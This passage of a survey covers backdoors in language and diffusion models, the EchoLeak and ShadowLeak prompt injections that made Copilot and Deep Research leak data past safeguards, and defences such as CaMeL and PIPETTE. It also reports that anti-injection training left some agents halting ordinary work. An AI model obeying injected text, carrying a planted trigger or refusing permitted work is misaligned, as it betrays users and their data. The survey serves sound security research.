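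A scanner can succeed with only a rough reconstruction of the trigger, because inexact triggers can also set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words the attacker had not chosen could set off a backdoor, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. An attacker could respond by training the model to ignore inexact triggers, as adversarial training sometimes did by accident in *Sleeper Agents*.

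### Triggers with no fixed wording

The scanner works best on backdoors in which a fixed string triggers a fixed reply. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss other kinds, such as those planted to identify a model's owner, and that it cannot examine a model available only through an API.

A trigger can also be a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it does not measure how the full scanner would perform. Still, the result suggests that a model has less to repeat from memory when its poisoned examples share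 a theme instead of a string.

A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the defender knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested methods for this case, which recovered triggers based on meaning from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. This requires further training of the model, which Microsoft's scanner avoids.

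### A mark in the starting noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so an attacker can put the trigger in that noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, consider a user who downloads an image model, measures the quality of its pictures and accepts it if they are as good as advertised. The attacker wants the model to pass this check but produce one chosen picture whenever the starting noise contains the trigger.

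For clean training images, nothing changes. For the poisoned share, the attacker replaces the usual mixing formula with

x_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

where y is the chosen picture and r is an image containing the mark, such as a face with a particular pair of glasses. With the noise settings from the first section, the weights of y, r and the noise are 0.28, 0.72 and 0.96 at step 500. At step 1,000 they are 0.006, 0.994 and 1.00. As the chosen picture fades, the marked image takes its place.

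Clean training therefore ends in noise with an average of zero, written N(0, I), while poisoned training ends in noise centred on r, written N(r, I). To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds the mark to the starting noise. The shift is hard to see in a single pixel, but averaging over many pixels reveals it. If the mark adds 0.5 to each of 100 values, their average rises by 0.5, while chance typically moves it by only 1/√100 = 0.1.

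The denoiser has to learn to undo the altered process. Each noising step now adds a little of r, so each denoising step must take a little away. With α_t = 1 − β_t, the output that the poisoned loss asks for is

ε + [√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)]·r

At step 1,000 the factor in front of r is about 0.5. The attacker must therefore change the loss as well as the data, which is easy for someone who trains the model but impossible for someone who only posts pictures online.

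Chou and colleagues fine-tuned published models from Google. Poisoning 5% of the data was enough for most combinations of mark and picture on small images, and 20% was enough on larger photographs of faces. The quality of ordinary pictures hardly suffered. With half the face data poisoned, the model scored 10% better than the clean model on the standard quality measure, so it would have passed the user's check.

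Chou and colleagues also found a simple defence by accident. At each step, the software can estimate the finished picture and clip its pixel values to the normal range of −1 to 1. Clipping disabled the backdoors without spoiling ordinary pictures. The formulas suggest why. With the mark present, subtracting the poisoned noise estimate at step 1,000 leaves about half of r, and dividing that by the image's weight of 0.006 gives almost 80 times r. Clipping removes nearly all of this, so generation no longer follows the path that the attacker trained. The researchers expect that more advanced attacks could withstand the defence.

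### Recovering the mark from the denoiser

The same shift gives a defender something to search for. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, look for a pattern τ that the denoiser M treats as a trigger at the last noising step, T:

E[M(ε + τ, T)] ≈ λ·τ

They set λ to 0.5 for models of the type used by Ho and colleagues, which matches the factor above. In a clean denoiser, adding τ to the input at step 1,000 should move the noise estimate by about τ instead of half of it, because the input is almost all noise and the best estimate of that noise is nearly the input itself. But real networks can respond oddly to inputs unlike their training data, so the search may return a pattern even for a clean model.

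*Elijah* therefore adds the pattern to many samples of noise and generates a picture from each. A backdoored model produces nearly the same picture every time, while a clean model usually produces varied pictures of poor quality because it never trained on shifted noise. The detector measures how much the pictures differ and how noisy they look. The defender can choose a false-alarm rate and set the detection threshold using clean models alone.

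An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models and report detection accuracy close to 100%. They could also remove a backdoor by training the model to respond to marked noise as it does to unmarked noise, using a frozen copy of the original model to keep its normal behaviour from drifting. Plain fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. Another detector, TERD, also relies on the shift in the noise.

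The 296 backdoored models came from only three attacks, which limits how far these results generalize. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that one of the three, TrojDiff, uses a whole image as its mark and gives it a separate schedule. The attacks differ in such details, but all of them shift the noise. *Elijah* has nothing to recover from an attack that does not.

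### Triggers in the prompt or the step number

Such attacks exist for text-to-image models, where the trigger can be a word. The benchmark *BackdoorDM* (2025) includes an attack that only mislabels some training images and leaves the noising process unchanged. Chou and colleagues mention another that alters only the text encoder, so the denoiser is clean.

Huang, Son and Xiong (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, hide the trigger in the step number. A denoiser receives this number as a list of sines and cosines that turn at different speeds ω_i. The similarity of two step numbers t and s is the average over the m speeds:

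k(t, s) = (1/m)·Σ cos(ω_i·(t − s))

Ordinary models use only about 1,000 step numbers. The attacker trains the model on a second, poisoned dataset with step numbers above that range. The network can easily tell apart numbers that differ by at least 1,000, because their similarity is around 0.1, compared with 1 for equal numbers. Later, tampered software passes the higher step numbers to the denoiser while the rest of the generation process runs as usual.

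A model trained on small images produced the attacker's picture 99.2% of the time with shifted numbers and 0.2% of the time with normal numbers. For a model of faces, the rates were 98.8% and 0.4%. Both were simple pixel-based models with a U-Net. A model's owner could also use this method, with a hidden set of watermarked pictures, to prove that a copy is theirs.

Huang and colleagues only propose defences. Software could check that the step number reaching the denoiser is the one the generation schedule produced. Their results also suggest a way to scan the weights. A model they trained without data for a given range of shifted step numbers produced only noise in that range, so a recognisable picture from an unused range would be a warning sign. Nobody has tested this scan against an attacker who tries to evade it.

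### Auditing shared image models

Most people who share customised image models upload small adapters. An adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 can take up about 25 megabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the whole model. Platforms such as Civitai host tens of thousands of customised models and rely mainly on uploaders to label models that depict real people or contain adult material.

*What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check whether a customised model has learned a particular concept, such as a celebrity or a cartoon character. Generating pictures and inspecting them is slow, and the auditor may not know which words bring out the concept. The method instead compares how the customised model and its base model denoise examples of the concept during the late steps, when the prompt has little influence. The base model is usually available because an adapter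 cannot run without it.

They tested 320 models they had trained themselves and 690 from Civitai. The method was more than 90% accurate and 18 to 40 times faster than earlier ones. A platform would still need people to review the results because, as with membership inference, most alarms could be false if only a small share of the models had learned the concept.

An auditor needs a list of concepts and example pictures of each, so the audit suits a platform that receives complaints about known people or characters. It cannot replace a backdoor scan, because it cannot find a secret trigger that produces a picture nobody thought to check for.

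### Files that run code when opened

Downloaded model files or their metadata can also contain malicious code, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft distinguishes this threat from poisoned weights. The attack exploits a file format that allows code to run during loading, so it works even if the weights are clean, and the attacker doesn't have to train anything or wait for a trigger.

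The two attacks also need different remedies. Malware scanners can look for malicious code in a file, and a format that stores only numbers keeps such code out altogether. Neither helps against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is itself stored as numbers. Retraining is a remedy for backdoors, but it does not stop malicious code from running when the file is opened.

The step-number attack combines poisoned weights with tampered software. The software only has to add a constant to the step counter, a change that a malware scanner would be unlikely to flag. Untampered software never sends the denoiser the shifted numbers, so the backdoor stays dormant.

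## EchoLeak: an email that Microsoft 365 Copilot obeyed

An attacker without access to a model's training data or files can still change what the model does by writing text that it will later read. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential material. Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

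EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves instructions in text that the software around the model will fetch, rather than sending them to the model directly. An injected instruction can work on any model that has learned to follow instructions, whereas a backdoor needs a trigger that the model learned in training.

### From an inbox to an outside server

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who can email an employee of the target company but has no account there and cannot ask Copilot anything. Copilot can read whatever the employee can, including confidential files.

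The email looks like ordinary business correspondence. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the employee's messages and files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The search picks up the outsider's email along with internal documents. The model treats sentences in the email as instructions and writes sensitive details from the other documents into a web address in its answer. The program that displays the answer contacts that address automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

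Microsoft had three safeguards: a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites that limited which addresses the program displaying the answers could contact. The researchers got past all three. The last two are ordinary web security measures, and either could have kept the data inside the company even after the model had followed the email's instructions.

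"Zero-click" means that the employee does not have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral's threat model still assumes that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally, and the search has to retrieve the email. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that did require a click. A researcher reported in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

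*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. A crafted email could make the tool search the user's inbox and send what it found to an outside address. Because the tool ran on the provider's servers, the request that sent the data might never appear in the records of the user's browser or company.

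### Five months to a repair

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functions. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public announcement followed on 11 June. Gruss thought five months was very long for a flaw of this kind, and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about it.

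Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before any customers were affected. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Outsiders probably have little means of checking this, because Copilot runs only as a hosted service. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a product in use, but it was researchers who demonstrated the theft, and nobody is known to have carried it out against a victim.

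The fixes that Reddy and Gujral mention change the software around the model. Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some settings. With such an option turned on, Copilot may leave out a message that the employee needs.

### One sequence without enforced ranks

The model receives Copilot's system prompt (its developer's standing instructions), the employee's question and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and attention processes every token the same way, whoever wrote it. The word "send" enters the network as the same list of numbers whether the employee or the stranger typed it, except for the part that encodes its position.

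Developers insert special tokens to mark where the user's turn or a retrieved document begins. The model learns what these markers mean only from examples in post-training. Transformers have one hard rule, the causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. A similar mask could hide the email, but then Copilot could not summarise it. The email has to influence Copilot's answer without determining Copilot's task, and attention weights cannot encode that difference.

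*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how well models keep track of these markers. The researchers put identical passages of web text behind five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Since only the marker varied, the classifier could not learn anything about style. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. When a passage was written in the typical style of a role other than the user's, the classifier gave that role an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's. The model's internal activity therefore depended mostly on how a passage was written.

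In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest level of role confusion measured by the classifier to 70% at the highest. This is a correlation, but it fits the explanation that text gains authority by resembling a trusted source. An attacker can create that resemblance through an email's style, even though they usually cannot control its marker.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

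Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that has been known for almost thirty years. SQL is a language for database commands. A vulnerable website builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into it, and if that text contains SQL, the database may execute it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The website first sends a fixed command with a gap, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and then sends the visitor's text separately. The database only compares that text with names, even if it contains SQL.

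In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. His example is recruitment software that asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. A database engine executes commands and stores or compares data, so a programmer can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training and markers try to teach it the difference between "instruction" and "data", but the underlying system has no such distinction. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way that parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

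David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into acting for someone who has fewer privileges than it does. Copilot was one, because it could read files that the author of the email could not. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make a successful attack less likely and less damaging. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should perhaps not use a language model for that task.

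The argument is strong as a description of current products but weaker as a prediction, because it relies on models continuing to represent instructions and data in the same way. Gruss also called the mixing of trusted and untrusted text the basic design flaw, but he thought either new models or mandatory controls in the applications could address it.

### Training a model to rank its sources

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) summarises three methods for strengthening the learned convention. Instruction Hierarchy trains a model to prioritise instructions from more privileged sources, so that the developer outranks the user and the user outranks a web page. StruQ puts instructions and data into separate channels and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instruction channel. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to the same injected text, teaching it to prefer the reply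 that does the authorised task.

Training helps against familiar attacks. When Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page with an ordinary injected command, all but one of the models leaked the data in at most 2% of attempts, and the other leaked it in 26%. But they suspect that the models had memorized what common attacks look like. In studies they cite, people and programs that kept adapting their attacks routinely succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores.

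He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran adaptive attacks on trained models using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks such as handling email and bank payments. Two search programs could revise an injection about 250 times per task, and the table gives the results of the stronger one:

| Model | Training against injections | Hijacked tasks | User's task completed under attack |
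|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction Hierarchy, built in by OpenAI | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | The same, plus PIPETTE | 10.0% | 82.5% |

These percentages come from only 40 tasks, so the drop with Meta-SecAlign, a version of SecAlign, was from seven hijacked tasks to five. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected model. The 92.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often GPT-OSS would fail in everyday use. Llama's low rate without any defence is not a sign of safety, since the model also completed few of its users' tasks.

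*SecPO* (2026) defines the problem so that the model should ignore every instruction in text that the software has not marked as trusted. This definition excludes requests such as "do what Anna asks in her email", where the user wants the agent to follow instructions from the data, so even perfect training would not teach the model to handle them.

### When a larger set of attacks gave a weaker agent

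Developers commonly use an automated tool to find injections that work, then train the agent to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether a tool that finds more attacks produces a safer agent. They used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both write injections using reinforcement learning.

The tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke into 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer managed 33.39% and 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on the 40 AgentDojo tasks, with three kinds of attack that neither had met in training. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, and trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of correct actions. The table shows the success rate of the most successful of the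 three attacks, including results for a third tool that the researchers built themselves:

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

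In three of the four settings, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. This compares two training sets, so it does not show that training made an agent weaker than no training would have. Only the first row has a large difference, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, while the other rows differ by one or two tasks. For Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger (1,783 injections against 1,671), so those two rows are weak evidence about the effect of collection size.

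He and colleagues think the tools kept reusing the same tricks. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools are meant to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that it met the requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To check for repetition, He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each successful injection, then tested how well the techniques collected so far could explain attacks from another source. RL-Hammer's score stopped rising early, at about 0.20 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell.

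Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward for new techniques:

r = s·(1 − E)

Here s is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed, and E is the share of the injection that known techniques explain. A successful rewording with E = 0.9 scores 0.1, while a successful injection with E = 0.2 scores 0.8. PIPETTE's score on the attacks from the other source reached about 0.60. It also found the most injections of the three tools (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), and its collection produced the most resistant agent in every row. A large collection is therefore not harmful in itself, and variety probably matters more than number. The tools also differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate variety as the cause.

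Training against injections can make an agent so cautious that it stops work whenever a document looks suspicious. Such an agent is hard to hijack but no longer does its job. When there was no attack, Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of AgentDojo's tasks without this training, about 16% after imitation training on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks, and between 26% and 30% after reinforcement learning.

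PIPETTE's training stage tries to avoid this loss by judging single tokens instead of only the final outcome. During training, the developer knows where the injection is. The software therefore calculates the probability of each token in the agent's output twice, once after an added note to ignore the injection and once after a note to follow it, and rewards

ln(P(token | ignore) / P(token | follow))

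A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 gets ln 6, or about 1.8, and one with the probabilities reversed gets about −1.8. A limit keeps extreme values from dominating. After this training, when there was no attack, Llama completed 41.2% of the tasks and Qwen3-4B completed 65.0%, up from 61.9%.

The search programs that attacked PIPETTE used small models of 4 billion parameters and had no instructions specific to this defence. A human team working for months, as Aim's did, would probably find more weaknesses.

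### Marking data in the embeddings

If the trouble is that a word has the same embedding whoever wrote it, developers could vary the embedding by source. *ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) does this by rotating the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leaving instructions unchanged. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−1, 3, −2, 0). The serving software selects which tokens to rotate based on their source, and nothing written in an email can undo the rotation.

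The researchers added the rotation to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary instructions that included no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with role markers and an explanatory prompt. They also tested segment embeddings, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to each token according to its role.

The main test placed an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should carry it out, or in the data, where it should not. The rotation raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with role markers. General usefulness hardly changed, except in one model where two measures gave conflicting results. Segment embeddings brought no consistent improvement. With either method, a classifier could identify the role perfectly from the first layer, but with segment embeddings this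 advantage largely disappeared in later layers.

The results for prompt injection were more uneven. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks hidden in text, and from 45% to 36% on another set with attacks unlike the standard ones. Two models account for nearly all of the second improvement. About half of the attacks in that set still worked on the other four models.

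To confirm that the rotation was responsible, the researchers left it out for the injected words only. The model then carried out the injected instruction almost twice as often. The rotation guarantees that the model receives information about each token's source, but it does not yet enforce priority between sources, because the model still has to learn how to use that information. Zverev and colleagues tested single exchanges with fixed attacks, and did not report how well the method works in a long agent session or against an attacker who adapts to it.

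### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Most companies that use a language model cannot retrain it or rotate its embeddings. *ResumeShield* (2026) points out that separation through fine-tuning requires the ability to train the model. These companies can still restrict the software around the model. David C recommends this in any case, and favours fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. One simple rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing.

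CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known design of this kind. CaMeL divides the work between two models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find the date of the next meeting in Anna's latest email and put it in the calendar. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract a date, and creates the entry. If the email also contains a command to search for passwords, the search is not run, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one.

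The email can still supply a false date, or in another task a false account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a rule and allows or denies the action. For example, a company could forbid payments to any account number that came from an outside email.

He and colleagues tested CaMeL and several simpler defences on Qwen3-4B. The table shows results averaged over five fixed attacks, each run on 420 AgentDojo tasks. The last column shows results from 97 tasks without an attack.

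| Defence | Hijacked | User's task completed under attack | Task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Mark the data in the prompt (Spotlighting) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after the data | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Delete suspicious documents (PromptGuard) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

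CaMeL prevented nearly all hijacking. When there was no attack, the agent's task completion rate was about four percentage points lower with CaMeL than without it, though on Llama it was one point higher. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop "comparatively modest" and expects it to shrink as models get better at writing programs. The drop is likely to be largest for tasks in which the next step depends on a document's contents, because the privileged model has to plan without reading the document.

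PIPETTE did better than CaMeL in every column, though PIPETTE's developers ran the test. The two also fail differently. A trained model resists each injection with some probability. If each of 200 emails had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A rule in CaMeL's interpreter gives the same result however the attacker phrases the email, but the rules cover only the actions that somebody thought to include. In EchoLeak, data leaked when a program displayed an answer, and a designer could easily overlook the need for a rule there.

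Meta's "rule of two" is a similar limit that is easy to remember. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* reports Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security's explanation of it at a 2026 conference. The programmer Simon Willison had identified three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of them in a session unless a person approves its actions.

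Copilot had all three properties, although the third was easy to miss. Reddy and Gujral note that it could not send email by itself, and the outside connection came from how its answer was displayed. A designer who counted only Copilot's official tools might have concluded that it met the rule. Fogel says the rule helps limit damage but is not a complete defence, because researchers have already demonstrated attacks on agents with only two of the properties. The rule can also make an agent less useful, since an email assistant that may not read outside mail, see private files or send anything without approval loses much of its purpose.

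### First in the ranking, rare in the records

In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published a new list of the ten greatest risks in language model applications. Security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, as Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP noted in the same document that prompt injection would not make the top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents.

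OWASP attributes the gap to companies' defensive work, which leaves fewer successful attacks to record. EchoLeak fits this explanation, since researchers found the flaw first and Microsoft fixed it before any known theft. Records may also miss successful attacks. In EchoLeak, the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image, and in ShadowLeak, the company's own monitoring might have shown nothing. The count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the danger, and the public records are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

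## Whisper Leak: what encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

EchoLeak worked because the attacker could put text in front of the model. Someone who only watches the network cannot do that, and encryption prevents them from reading the conversation, but they can still see how large each packet of data is and when it arrives. Packet sizes and timing are side channels, by-products of a computation that carry information about it. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used them to tell whether somebody was asking a chatbot about a particular subject. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi.

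### Word lengths in packet sizes

Most chat services stream replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. The usual encryption adds a constant number of bytes to whatever it encrypts, so a longer token makes a larger packet.

Suppose a service sends one token per packet with 100 bytes of overhead, and a reply begins "You should see a doctor". The tokens have 3, 7, 4, 2 and 7 characters, counting the space before each later word. An observer can recover these lengths by subtracting 100 from each packet size. "The doctor was a friend" has the same token lengths, so they do not determine the wording, but a longer reply leaves fewer plausible candidates. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess replies from such lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%.

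A service can hide the lengths in several ways. The table applies them to the five words above, assuming that the model needs 20 milliseconds per token:

| Method | Packet sizes in bytes | Text plus padding | Extra wait for the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103, 107, 104, 102, 107 | 23 bytes | None |
| Pad every token to 16 bytes | 116, 116, 116, 116, 116 | 80 bytes | None |
| Add 0 to 15 random bytes to each token | For example 111, 109, 118, 103, 114 | About 60 bytes on average | None |
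| Send five tokens together | 123 | 23 bytes | 80 milliseconds |

Fixed padding still reveals the number of tokens and the pauses between them. Random padding uses less bandwidth, but some of the pattern remains over a long reply. Batching needs no extra bandwidth and hides everything except the total length of each batch, but the text appears in bursts.

### One question among 10,000 conversations

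McDonald and Bar Or tried to identify the topic of a conversation, not recover its text. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models. As background they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and arrival times, and tested them on 20 versions of the question left out of training. They compared LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network for sequences; and an adapted version of the small transformer DistilBERT.

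A classifier's precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two into one score, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and about 50% for guessing in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. (The paper reports above 98% for these 17, but its results list only 13 models at 98% or more.) Packet sizes alone were usually enough for a high score, while timing alone gave about 70% on average.

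Nearly half the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, far more than a real observer would see. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a setting with one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, and for eight of them it was still 100% at 50% recall.

These figures look more certain than they are. A projected precision of 100% means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, and the test seems to have contained only about 2,340 background conversations. Four models have the same projected precision of 10.5% at a recall of 50%, which is what a single false alarm among 2,340 would produce:

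0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,340) ≈ 0.105

A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.13% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 2,340 conversations. Among 10,000 conversations it would raise about 13, and at a recall of 20% its precision would be 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or ran five trials with different random splits, which makes a rate that high less likely, but they warn that the projections should be read conservatively. Microsoft's own account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), adds that the amount and variety of the data limit the estimates.

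The target was also narrower than a topic, since it consisted of 100 versions of nearly the same question, and the background covered every subject. The test therefore cannot show whether a classifier would confuse money laundering with tax fraud. On the other hand, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and a patient observer could combine several conversations by the same person.

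Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested broader categories in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. Their classifier sorted prompts into six kinds, such as summaries, code and mathematics, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. It also identified which of ten open models had written a reply 97.7% of the time. The researchers hosted the models themselves, used only 60 different prompts, and assumed that the observer knew all the possible categories and models in advance.

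### Padding at OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds a field of random text of random length to each streamed piece of a reply. Microsoft's Azure service adopted the same method, and Mistral a similar one. Some other providers declined to act, and several never answered.

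The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models did:

| Defence | Combined score without it | Combined score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding (on Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per token |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives later and in bursts |
| Decoy packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

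Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already sent about 18 tokens at a time, and its projected precision was still 100% at a recall of 5%.

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, which is surprising given a score of 92.9%. The claim is more plausible when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against Azure's GPT-4o mini without padding, but its projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%, so most of the people flagged would have asked about something else. These false alarms protect users less if the observer can watch the same person for months and wait for repeated alarms.

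### A fast reply shows that someone sent the same text

Other leaks come from techniques that speed up a model. Many services keep the KV cache of a prompt for a while, so that a later prompt with the same opening needs less computation. If customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a fast reply that another has recently sent the same opening.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) estimates the time to load a stored opening by multiplying the number of tokens by the cache size per token and dividing by the memory's speed. With invented but plausible values of 0.1 megabytes per token and 2 million megabytes per second, loading 5,000 tokens takes 0.25 milliseconds. A server that processes 20,000 new tokens per second would need 250 milliseconds to compute the same 5,000 from scratch. That difference is easy to measure over the internet, but a single cached token saves only about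 0.05 milliseconds.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers measured how long the second account waited for the first token of the reply, and compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts. They used a very strict significance threshold of 10⁻⁸.

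Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, though only for a model that turns text into vectors. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within a customer's organization, as both companies documented.

An attacker can therefore check a guess about what someone else sent. Recovering an unknown prompt word by word is much harder, and Gu and colleagues did not manage it. They could not reliably detect one additional cached token, and every probe puts the attacker's guess into the cache, which spoils repeated measurements. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* recovered prompts, but Gu and colleagues object that the experiment ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and needed over 200 measurements per token. A prompt that follows a standard form, with only one private detail to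 guess, might be an easier target.

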